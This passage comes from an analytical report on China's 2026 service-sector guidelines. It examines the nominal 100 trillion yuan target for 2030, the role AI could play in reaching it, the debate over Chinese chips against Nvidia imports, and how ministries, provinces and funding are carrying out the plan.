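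The figure also began as a forecast. Zhang Shasha reported on 13 April, eight days before the guidelines came out, that the NDRC projected a service sector of more than 100 trillion yuan during the plan period. State television likewise said, in a report carried by 环球网, that value added was "expected" to pass that mark. The State Council seems to have adopted its planners' forecast as its goal. The guidelines could still be useful, since their other aims concern quality, but reaching 100 trillion yuan would be poor evidence that they had worked.

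### What prices do to the target

How demanding the target is depends on prices. Real growth measures the increase in a sector's output with price changes taken out, while nominal growth measures the increase in its value at current prices. If a barber gives 1,000 haircuts at 50 yuan one year and 1,050 at 49 yuan the next, his real growth is 5%, but his takings rise from 50,000 to 51,450 yuan, which is nominal growth of 2.9%. China's headline growth rates are real, while the totals in trillions of yuan are nominal.

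The State Council did not say whether the target is nominal or in constant prices, but it is almost certainly nominal. The NDRC calculates the 20 trillion yuan increase by subtracting 2025's nominal figure from 100 trillion, and the milestones of 60, 70 and 80 trillion were also nominal. A target in constant prices would normally come with a base year, and this one has none.

A nominal target is easier to hit when prices rise and harder when they fall. The next table shows by how much, starting from 80.89 trillion yuan in 2025.

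| Yearly change in service prices | Real growth needed to reach 100 trillion | Size in 2030 at 5.4% real growth | Size in 2030 at 4.5% real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 0.7% | 3.6% | 109.0 trillion | 104.4 trillion |
| Flat | 4.3% | 105.2 trillion | 100.8 trillion |
| Down 1% | 5.4% | 100.1 trillion | 95.9 trillion |
| Down 2% | 6.5% | 95.1 trillion | 91.1 trillion |

If prices fell by 1% a year and services kept growing at 2025's pace for all five years, the sector would only just reach the 100 trillion yuan target. If growth slowed to 4.5% with the same fall in prices, it would miss the target by about 4 trillion yuan.

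Rising prices are helping so far. Services produced 62.83 trillion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, about 6% more in nominal terms than the 59.30 trillion that the statistics bureau first reported for the same months of 2025. Real growth was 5.2%, so service prices rose by roughly 0.7%. The bureau may have revised the 2025 figure since, but probably not by much. Mao said in October that GDP had grown by 5.7 trillion yuan over the period, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), which is close to the 5.6 trillion that the original figures give.

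If the fourth quarter is similar, services will end 2026 at about 85.7 trillion yuan. They would then need to grow only 3.9% a year in nominal terms to reach the target.

Falling prices could return, though. Factory prices in China fell for 41 months before rising in March 2026. At the April briefing, a Reuters reporter told Mao that markets generally attributed the rise to higher oil prices rather than stronger demand, while Mao called it an important positive signal. By September, factory prices were 5.0% higher than a year earlier, but consumer prices were up only 0.9%. If oil prices fall and households stay cautious, a couple of years of falling service prices are quite possible. Given the progress so far, those years would have to be fairly bad for China to miss the target.

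### Dollars and shares of GDP

English-language reports give the target as $14 trillion, $14.58 trillion or $14.7 trillion. The yuan figure is the same in each, and the dollar figures differ mostly because of the exchange rate used. Xinhua used about 6.86 yuan to the dollar, which gives $14.58 trillion. Yao used 6.8159, which gives $14.67 trillion, and the headline of Reuters' *China Targets $14.7 Trillion Services Sector by 2030* (2026) rounds that up. Caixin's $14 trillion seems to come from either an older rate or dropping the decimals. At the rate Reuters used in January, the target was worth $14.3 trillion.

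The yuan has risen since January. At the rate in Xinhua's October report on GDP, 100 trillion yuan is about $14.9 trillion, some $550 billion more than in January, though the target in yuan has not changed. Nobody knows what the exchange rate will be in 2030, so the yuan figure is the only one worth tracking.

The target of 100 trillion yuan is about 71% of China's 2025 GDP, which was about 140 trillion yuan. This figure, rounded to "70% of current GDP", compares services in 2030 with the whole economy five years earlier. It does not mean that services will make up 70% of China's economy in 2030, because the rest of the economy will grow too.

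The target doesn't require services to make up a larger share of the economy. If services and GDP both grow by 4.3% a year in nominal terms, services will reach 100 trillion yuan and still be 57.7% of GDP. In the first three quarters of 2026, nominal GDP grew faster, by about 5.5%. At that pace, GDP would reach about 183 trillion yuan in 2030, and 100 trillion yuan of services would be only 55% of it. For services to make up 60%, they would have to reach 110 trillion yuan.

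The official case is partly about changing what kind of economy China has. Fu Yifu, a researcher at Su Shang Bank, told 上海证券报 that the point is to fix structural weaknesses and become more efficient, not just to raise services' share of the economy. That aim is reasonable, but a total in yuan can't measure it. Services could meet the target even if the economy came to rely slightly more on factories than it does now.

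### How much of the target needs AI

The service sector can probably reach 100 trillion yuan without any contribution from AI, if growth and prices stay near their 2026 levels. Only 20.2% of larger service firms used AI in 2024, according to 中国信息报 (2026). Services grew by 5.4% in 2025. Even if AI had contributed a full percentage point of that, which would be a lot given how few firms had adopted it a year earlier, the remaining 4.4% growth rate would be enough to reach the target at flat prices.

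AI would matter more in a weaker economy. If prices fell by 1% a year and real growth dropped to 4.5%, as in one case in the table, AI or something else would have to add another 0.9 percentage points of real growth every year for the sector to reach 100 trillion yuan. That is a large effect across a sector that includes nursing homes, lorry drivers and primary schools, where software can take over only some of the work.

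Ke said on 28 April that software and IT services, the AI-related part of the sector, took in 15.48 trillion yuan in 2025 and had been growing by 15.1% a year. That figure is revenue, so it can't be treated as a share of the service sector's 80.89 trillion yuan of value added. Software firms also grew quickly before agents and coding tools were common, so their growth is not necessarily due to AI.

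Success with AI could make the target harder to reach, because the target is nominal. Suppose a translation agency uses a large model to translate twice as many pages, and competition forces it to halve its price per page. Its customers are better off and its real output has doubled, but its revenue is unchanged. If it also has to pay a model supplier, its value added falls. The customers would spend the money they saved on something else, perhaps other services or goods.

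## Whether China should build the plan on its own chips and models

A hotel chain that rents an AI booking agent also depends on the maker of the chips the agent runs on. For the world's most advanced AI, that maker is usually the American company Nvidia. The service guidelines do not direct firms to avoid Nvidia's chips, but other Chinese policies push them to do so, and analysts disagree about how far those policies should go.

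### Ding's speech in Fuzhou

Ding Xuexiang gave the keynote at the opening of the 9th Digital China Summit in Fuzhou. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026), he said China should develop AI through self-reliance and independent innovation, let applications drive that development, and build AI more deeply into the real economy. He also called for closer coordination among companies along the AI industry chain and for cooperation with other countries on compute, data and talent. He said AI must remain safe and under human control.

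Foreign reports focused on the first point. Ding argued that Chinese AI needs independent innovation "to have the confidence to withstand any containment or suppression", as translated in Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026). He also wanted "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies", which presumably means chips, the software that runs on them and the machines that make them. "At all costs" is Trivium's phrase, and Xinhua's headline gave equal weight to cooperation and self-reliance.

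Self-reliance and cooperation are compatible in principle, because a country that makes good chips can still buy foreign ones, probably on better terms. They conflict while domestic chips are slower and harder to use, because customers would mostly buy foreign chips if they were free to choose.

A year before the guidelines, Xi had already called for an entirely "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software, according to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, a background page from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

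### From speech to policy

The government's January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing had already set a 2027 deadline for China's key AI technologies to achieve "secure and reliable supply", in CSET's translation. The goal has no percentage attached, so officials have some freedom in deciding whether they have met it. They are unlikely to count an American supplier as secure and reliable, because the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, though a foreign supplier could in theory qualify.

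China also blocked Meta, the American owner of Facebook, from buying Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. Semafor saw this decision and the limits on chip imports as signs that Beijing wants to do without foreign suppliers and keep its most advanced technology at home.

By July, the Chinese internet company Tencent was reportedly buying Manus for more than Meta's competing offer, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of field reports from an AI conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). If so, the founders may have lost nothing, and a maker of the kind of agents the guidelines want firms to buy stays in Chinese hands. Other founders may still take the block as a warning. Graylin also found Beijing reluctant to let leading firms list their shares abroad, which leaves investors with fewer ways to get their money out. That fits badly with the guidelines' promise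 of further opening to foreign capital.

The third step concerned chips directly. Caixin's *Business Brief (May 25)* (2026) reports that on 22 May the NDRC said it would guide Chinese AI models to adapt to Chinese chips, so that AI develops independently and securely. The one-sentence account gives no deadline or quota. The statement still carries some weight, because the NDRC also coordinates the service guidelines and can raise the subject with every ministry that reports to it on them.

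### Moving a model to another chip

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, and in principle any AI chip can do the arithmetic needed to run it. The hard part is the code between the model and the chip. Each operation in a model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, relies on a small program called a kernel, which splits the work among the chip's processing units and controls when they fetch data from memory. If the kernel is poorly written, the chip spends much of its time waiting instead of computing.

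Most developers write their models for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which comes with a large stock of well-tuned kernels. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes an equivalent called CANN for its Ascend chips. Engineers have to rewrite kernels tuned for Nvidia to suit the Ascend's different layout, and check that the answers still match, because small rounding differences can build up over a long calculation. Then they have to test the whole system again with many chips exchanging data under real traffic.

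The software for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The group considers CANN far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, though Huawei first released CANN in 2018. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help. They still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

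Huawei's manufacturing problems probably make testing harder. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains that only some of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the full specification, so the company sells the Ascend 950 in many versions with different combinations of the two. Code that runs well on one version may need adjusting for another.

DeepSeek has since done much of this work for its own models. On 30 September it released Ascend support for six of its low-level tools, including libraries for multiplying matrices and for sending data between chips. The financial site 中财网, in *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), reports that one demanding calculation now runs at 98.5% of the Ascend hardware's peak speed. Few companies have engineers who could do that. A firm that rents a model over the internet doesn't need them, but a bank that wants to run one on its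 own machines might.

### The case for self-reliance

Supporters of self-reliance usually start with history. *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates the turning point to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. According to the article, Chinese companies then saw that a chip, an operating system or a supply chain could become an impassable barrier overnight. It argues that the best time to develop Chinese chips was seven years ago and the second-best time is now.

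Xi had drawn a similar lesson a year earlier. After American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, he told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", Kristy Loke writes in her part of the collection by Graylin and colleagues. China can lose access to foreign models as well as chips. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in 2024, according to MERICS's timeline.

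The other main argument is that chips improve when demanding customers have to use them. Nvidia gained part of its lead this way. Leading AI companies expose bottlenecks in its chips, which Nvidia then fixes in software or in its next design. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies could do the same for Huawei, because scarce compute gives them a reason to tune their code closely to the hardware. They may also be more willing than American companies to share their designs with a chipmaker.

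DeepSeek is the best example so far. 凤凰网 repeats a story from Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, once visited DeepSeek to consult its young engineers. Lee says they suggested changes to the design of Nvidia's chips. If so, they can presumably help Huawei too.

China has good reason to fear being cut off, but the risk is greater for some technologies than for others. A foreign cloud service or model can stop working the day an embargo begins. China has mostly dealt with this risk for models, since its leading developers publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download and keep. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so an embargo on chips would mainly prevent expansion, which is still serious because demand for AI is growing so fast.

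### The dispute over the H200

The sharpest disagreement is about the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though no longer its newest. The US government eased its export rules for the H200 in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia restarted production for Chinese customers in March. But by late April it had sold no H200s to China, according to US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick.

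Trivium China thought Ding's remarks helped explain this and called keeping the chips out "a huge mistake". Trivium wrote that Chinese AI labs earn roughly a hundredth of what their American rivals do, and that the shortage of compute is limiting their growth. The industry had been warning for months that it lacked the chips to serve its customers. Chinese chipmakers need those AI companies to earn enough to buy a lot of chips, so a policy that holds the companies back eventually hurts the chipmakers too.

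*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, supports this view, although it argues that Washington should not sell the H200. It calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. CFR wants to deny China this gain and Trivium wants China to accept it, but both think it would be large.

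The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied to Lutnick that Nvidia demanded full payment in advance with no refunds, and that this was unfair when American policy was so unpredictable. That would be a good reason for a company to hesitate, but it does not explain why the government should stop one that is willing to take the risk. Supporters of self-reliance have a better answer in the argument about demanding customers, since few labs would spend months rewriting their code for Ascend if plenty of H200s were available.

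New evidence for both sides has emerged since April. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-family products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This looks like rationing, which is milder than the complete refusal that Trivium criticised.

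Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) points out that new American export rules had come out the day before.

The halt supports the case for self-reliance, since a company that had planned its next data centre around the H200 would now be unable to go ahead as planned. But Beijing had already been holding back most of the chips itself, so the halt isn't a clear example of foreigners cutting China off. The Hong Kong stockpile supports Trivium's case more clearly, because hundreds of thousands of powerful chips were idle a short drive from companies that wanted them.

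### How much compute China can make

Analysts often measure compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

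Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The Russian technology site ServerNews (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that puts this rented capacity at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Other companies buy chips on the grey market. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal told Zheng (*China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, 2026) that a significant number still reach China that way.

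| Compute | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |
| Foreign cloud capacity used by Chinese firms in 2026 | about 1 million | ServerNews |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 | AsiaOne |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so each H200 in Hong Kong counts as one H100. Together, the chips there have about two thirds of the rated computing power of everything Huawei will make this year. Their share of usable computing power is probably higher, because Nvidia's software is better.

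Huawei's output is low mainly because it is short of memory. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory, in which layers of memory chips stacked beside the processor feed it data very quickly. Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. By Epoch AI's estimate, only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind, which Huawei can probably buy at home. The other third or so, about 510,000 nominally domestic chips, depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, or have smuggled in since. The stockpile is likely to run out this year.

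This weakens one part of the case for keeping the H200 out. Protection from imports helps an industry that lacks customers, but Huawei is short of memory. It could probably sell every Ascend chip it can make in 2026 even if all 600,000 H200s entered China tomorrow. Protection can still give AI companies a reason to work on Huawei's software. A ration of H200s would preserve most of that incentive because companies would still be short of chips, so Beijing's approach in the autumn was easier to defend than a complete ban. But a ration of 10,000 chips per company is small, and the evidence favours a bigger one.

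Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the gap at a single site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the site's cooling units. They estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the buildings could supply to computers. They then used Huawei's past chip sales to judge which chips were inside.

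Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, though the figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about an eighth. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A fourth building should bring the campus to about 104,000 by the end of December, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 in early 2028.

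China is much less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The United States therefore has a little over twice China's capacity, while Nvidia's chip output is roughly 25 times Huawei's.

2030 is the date that matters for the service plan. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would still make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. But Chinese memory production is growing fast, and Epoch AI thinks that, on optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but for a chain of clinics in Sichuan, it matters more that Chinese output could be 14 to 20 times what it is now.

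### Training needs more than running

Training an AI model and running it make different demands on chips. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires tens of thousands of chips to work on the same calculation for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results. One slow chip or faulty connection can hold up the rest. Running a finished model, called inference, takes a much smaller group of chips for each request, and if one group fails, another can take over. A country can run models in many medium-sized data centres, so Horinger's size matters much less for inference than for training.

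China still depends heavily on Nvidia for training. Graylin reported in July that Chinese labs train their frontier models largely on recent Nvidia chips they access through partners abroad. People in the industry told him Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, has allegedly used Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

But training on Chinese chips is possible. The Chinese AI company Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend, according to Graylin's co-contributor Paul Triolo. China AI Dispatch's *The harder half* reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it no longer needs imported chips for large-scale training. As evidence, Meituan cites a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which it says it trained on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware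 Claims* discusses whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

Shan and Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, call Huawei's software and tools "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on them by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI, however, still puts CANN years behind CUDA. These views may be closer than they seem, because Shan and Patel are describing what DeepSeek's exceptional engineers can do with Huawei's tools, which an ordinary company would find harder to use.

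Chinese models are not far behind American ones, even though China depends on foreign chips to train them. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, so Chinese state media went too far, at least for the strongest systems, when they said earlier in 2026 that the gap had "largely disappeared". Several experts broadly agreed with the state media claim when Zheng interviewed them for the German broadcaster DW in July. Triolo told Zheng that Chinese models are good enough for most applications and cheaper to run.

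China needs only "good enough" models to carry out the service guidelines. An agent that processes insurance claims does not have to be the best in the world at mathematics. If a foreign embargo stopped China from training better models, service firms could keep using their current ones, which most are far from using fully.

### What DeepSeek showed in December

The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can run models commercially came on 1 December, when DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The chips already handle substantial traffic from real users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the system typically began to answer after 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which is faster than anyone can read.

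DeepSeek's announcement, carried in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, went further. It said real business had now proved that the new generation of Chinese chips could provide inference "to the highest standard". DeepSeek has an interest in saying so, since it works closely with Huawei and, according to Graylin, is partly state-owned. But it also released the code, so competitors with the same chips can check the claim.

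The figures might be worse for other users because they depend on reusing stored text. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of them, leaving fewer than 2,800 new ones to read. A chip processed 929,600 tokens a second counting the stored text, and 26,030 counting only new tokens. A service that answers short, unrelated questions would save much less processing.

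AI agents, however, fit this pattern well. At each step, an agent usually rereads its instructions and earlier results, so most of the text it reads is repeated. Suppose an AI agent takes 20 steps to process an insurance claim and reads 98,000 tokens at each step. That is almost two million tokens, which one chip could read in about two seconds at DeepSeek's rate. Writing the replies takes more chips and more time, but the order of magnitude is encouraging for a plan to get ordinary firms to use agents.

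The economics look reasonable too. DeepSeek calculated that each chip earned about 118 yuan (roughly $18) an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version of the chip that DeepSeek used. A chip that stayed this busy would earn back its price in under two months. Electricity, servers, staff and low demand at night would make the real payback period much longer, but there is a wide margin to absorb them.

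The Ascend chips may also be better value for running models than for training them. Nvidia's B300 does over three times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, on Epoch AI's figures. But when a model is generating an answer, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read data from memory, and the two chips may be about equal on that measure per dollar.

The 950DT is also one of Huawei's scarcest chips, because it needs high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026. DeepSeek has shown that the chip works well enough, but not that the supply is sufficient. In July, experts told Zheng that the shortage was still limiting how fast Chinese companies could expand their inference capacity.

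Moving everyday use to Ascend could ease the pressure elsewhere. Brokerage research quoted by 中财网 describes a two-track system in which models run on Ascend and labs keep their Nvidia chips for training. This seems the most sensible division for the next few years, and it roughly matches what Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to do. It also suits the service sector because China restricts sending data abroad. A Chinese lab can train a model in Malaysia, but a hospital in Wuhan would run into those restrictions if it used a foreign data centre for its patients' records.

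Chinese service firms will have to compete with foreign customers for the chips, though. Graylin found that text-based AI earns little money inside China and that paid use is growing mainly through foreign customers. An AI company short of chips has good reason to serve the customers who pay best, many of whom are now abroad. The guidelines' support for buying models and agents could make domestic customers more attractive, but it would also increase demand for the same scarce chips.

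## Whether the guidelines are being carried out

Ministries and provinces have been quick to issue policy documents. Wei and He reported from an NDRC news conference that by 29 September, five months after the guidelines came out, ministries had issued 81 supporting measures, and 27 provinces had held service-sector conferences and published their own plans. It is much harder to tell whether a clinic or a freight company works differently as a result, because most of the official figures are counts of documents, projects and firms on lists.

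### How an opinion reaches a company

The State Council can't order a private travel agency to buy an AI agent, so it works through officials, who each have reasons to satisfy the level above them.

Ministries write action plans and provinces set local goals. On 7 July the NDRC held a video meeting with ministries and provinces and told them to set quantified targets, according to Yicai. Ministries and provinces have supplied nearly all the numbers apart from the 100 trillion yuan.

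Someone is also responsible for each target. The Shanghai municipal government names the responsible agencies after every task in its plan. The market regulator, for example, has lead responsibility for spreading AI through the city's advertising industry. Shaanxi province is preparing indicators to assess how its localities develop services, with different standards for different types of place. Chongqing, a city of provincial rank in the south-west, will hold regular "horse-race" contests between its districts, according to 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推进服务业扩能提质行动方案（2026—2027年）* (2026).

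Rivalry between provinces also gives them some reason to expand their service sectors. *北方第一省，紧追粤苏浙* (Cheng Xiaoling, 2026) describes Shandong's embarrassment that its service sector is some 30 billion yuan smaller than Zhejiang's, even though its economy is bigger. Shandong now promises to run services "like industry" and is copying a system from manufacturing in which a senior official takes charge of each supply chain.

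Funding comes late in carrying out a policy, usually through a call for projects. For example, to carry out the AI+ initiative, which predates the guidelines, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) invited companies to submit projects. It wanted at least 10 public service platforms, 100 technical breakthroughs and 200 model applications by the end of 2027.

Shenzhen's industry bureau runs a subsidy scheme for AI projects, which could include a freight forwarder's AI agent for filling in customs forms. Before approving any money, the bureau checks the application, convenes experts, commissions an audit, visits the site and publishes the result for objections. Fujian's industry department, 福建省工业和信息化厅 (2026), accepts only AI products that customers already use with clear results. That rule keeps out products that exist only on paper, but it also means that the subsidy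 mostly rewards decisions companies have already made.

Local targets are also smaller than national ones. Shanghai, with almost 25 million people, turned the national goal of 70% penetration for agents and terminals into a target of 200 model applications. The rest of the national goal has to be met by firms copying these applications because they expect to profit.

### The industry ministry's counts

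The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has issued the two plans most relevant to AI in services. The first, announced on 31 August, is a drive to build up AI application service providers, which are companies that plan, install, run and secure AI systems for customers. An insurer without AI engineers, for example, would hire such a provider to set up a claims agent. 祝 (2026) reports in *建立AI应用服务商资源池，工信部部署专项行动* that MIIT wants more than 2,000 of these providers in a national pool by the end of 2026 and at least 3,000 by the end of 2027. Every province with a national pilot zone for AI must have at least 100 providers.

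The pool is a register of providers, and local officials begin by surveying those already in business, including state-owned ones, according to *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* (Chu, 2026). Most of the first 2,000 will therefore be companies that existed before the drive, since MIIT allowed only four months to find them. MIIT was also still drafting the standards for what counts as a provider. A province that is short of its 100 providers could probably find a few more by interpreting the definition loosely, and it has a reason to, because MIIT promises to give regions that do well preference in its other policies and projects.

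Other parts of the notice could make more difference to customers. MIIT wants officials to try incentives for the first buyers of a new product, and "risk compensation", which normally means that the government bears part of the loss if something goes wrong. It also encourages providers to station engineers at the customer's premises, which is sensible because an agent that works well in a demonstration can still fail on a hospital's twenty-year-old billing codes. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, told Chu that providers can serve clients who could not afford the investment themselves.

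The second plan, which MIIT issued in September, covers AI in the software industry. By 2028 MIIT wants to extend AI coding tools to 20,000 larger software firms, carry out 100 projects to upgrade such firms with AI, create 100 model applications of agent software and incubate at least five important open-source projects, according to Legal Daily's *工业和信息化部印发《“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案》* (2026). Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) mentions intelligent upgrades across critical software systems for 2030 but gives no comparable numbers.

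The target of 20,000 firms is the most ambitious but also the easiest to meet formally, because a company where three programmers use a coding tool would presumably count just as one where everybody does. Software firms have strong reasons to buy these tools anyway, so MIIT may reach the target without changing many firms' decisions. The 100 agent applications are a better test of the policy if officials choose them strictly, since other firms can examine them and ask what they cost.

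Numerical targets of this kind are common in Chinese AI policy. The January plan for AI in manufacturing calls for 500 typical applications and 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027. Chongqing alone plans 2,000 high-quality datasets for services by the same year. 福州晚报's *福建省印发服务业扩能提质行动方案 2030年增加值力争超4万亿元* (2026) puts Fujian's goal at just over 120 datasets by 2030, although its service sector is much larger than Chongqing's. Officials in these places can't all mean the same thing by a dataset, so adding up or comparing their totals isn't very informative.

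### What the provinces have promised

Most provinces have set a target size for their service sector in 2030. *2030年服务业百万亿目标31省如何分解？* (李, 2026) puts the combined targets of eight of the ten largest provincial economies at almost 55 trillion yuan, more than half of the national target. Not all of these targets are responses to the guidelines, since Sichuan had announced its target of 5 trillion yuan before the State Council's document came out.

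Four of the local plans differ in how they treat AI. The figures for Jiangsu come from 신화망's *中, '서비스업'을 '미래 엔진'으로...생산·생활·신흥 분야 3대 축 강화* (2026), a Korean-language Xinhua report. The 2030 figures for Chongqing come from the Chongqing municipal government's *Chongqing Targets 2.5 Trillion Yuan Service Economy by 2030* (2026).

| Place | Services in 2030 | Main AI items |
|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | Over 11 trillion yuan | General and industry models, AI coding, an open-source AI community |
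| Jiangsu | About 10 trillion yuan | A separate plan for AI in industrial software, 2026 to 2028 |
| Shanghai | About 6 trillion yuan | AI in industrial software, finance, advertising, recruitment and medicine; vouchers for compute and models |
| Chongqing | Over 2.5 trillion yuan | 400 agents by 2027; cheap, modular AI services for small manufacturers |

Shanghai's plan covers the use of AI in particular services in the most detail. It mentions large models for recruitment, automated job interviews, robots for elderly care and agents that help doctors in local clinics. In its plan for software and information services, Shanghai also expects the industry to produce over 1.1 trillion yuan of value added in 2030, which would be almost a fifth of the 6 trillion.

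The Guangdong provincial government writes more about producing AI than about using it. It wants to develop "unicorns", private startups worth over a billion dollars, in AI and software. Its service plan also includes a push for self-reliance that is not in the State Council's text, calling for an "independent and controllable" system of domestic information technology. Within the province, Shenzhen intends to promote agents and models sold as services.

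Chongqing has built its plan around its car and electronics factories. Officials there cite the carmaker Seres, whose digital platform connects more than 300 suppliers and customers. They want small manufacturers to be able to rent similar tools.

These goals imply fairly fast growth. Jiangsu's services produced 7.69 trillion yuan in 2025 and would have to grow by about 5.4% a year to reach 10 trillion. Shanghai needs 5.9% a year to go from 4.5 to 6 trillion, Shandong 5.2% to reach 7.2 trillion, and Chongqing 4.8% to go from 1.98 to 2.5 trillion. 江西日报's *力争到2030年增加值达2.5万亿元 江西服务业如何落子?* (2026) puts the rate for Jiangxi, a poorer inland province, at about 5.6%.

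All five are above the 4.3% that the country needs. Together they plan to grow from about 21.7 trillion to 28.2 trillion yuan, or 30%. If every province did the same, China's services would reach 105 trillion yuan in 2030. Local targets often exceed national ones in China because each level of government tends to add something to the target from above. The higher targets are fairly harmless in this case, since services have lately grown at more than 5% a year in real terms. In a bad year, though, officials in Jiangsu would be under more pressure to find growth, or to overstate it, than the national target alone would create.

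### The money

The central government's service development fund is small. It was due to end in 2025, but in June the finance and commerce ministries extended it until 2028. It shrank from about 7.3 billion yuan in 2025 to a budget of about 6.9 billion (roughly $1 billion) for 2026, according to 第一财经's *服务业发展资金延续至2028年，推动AI在消费领域普及应用* (2026). That is less than one yuan for every 10,000 yuan that the service sector produces. An even split among 31 provinces would give each about 220 million yuan, less than the 300 million that Shanghai set aside for model vouchers in 2025.

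The ministries added the spread of "AI and other emerging technologies" in consumption to the fund's purposes. A city could presumably use the money for AI guides in museums or AI-equipped shops, but such projects would have to share the fund with rural retail, cold storage, supply chains and other older purposes.

The formula for dividing part of the fund among provinces has also changed. The development of services "and related work" now has a weight of about 60%, spending and management of the money about 30%, and help for particular regions 10%. Under the old rules, groundwork had 20%, development indicators 30%, performance or use of funds 30% and other factors 20%. Li Xuhong, deputy head of the Beijing National Accounting Institute, told Economic Information Daily that the new weights shift the emphasis from "dividing money" to results. The change looks smaller than that, because the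 old formula already gave half the weight to groundwork and development. The new one combines the two, which makes it harder to see how much a province gains from improving its services and how much from groundwork.

The yearly performance assessment may be a stronger incentive. The credit-rating agency Dagong (2026) writes in *服务业扩能提质背景下，国有资本运营公司盘活服务资产新思路* that each year's assessment is the main basis for the next year's allocation. Provinces that waste the money therefore risk getting less the next year.

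Bank loans matter far more than the fund. Medium- and long-term loans to the service sector stood at 76.22 trillion yuan at the end of June, up 6.4% from a year earlier. The increase of about 4.6 trillion yuan is over 600 times the fund's budget. Little of it can be due to the guidelines, which were only two months old at the end of June. The central bank and seven other agencies did not issue their 19 measures on finance for services until September, 上海证券报 reported.

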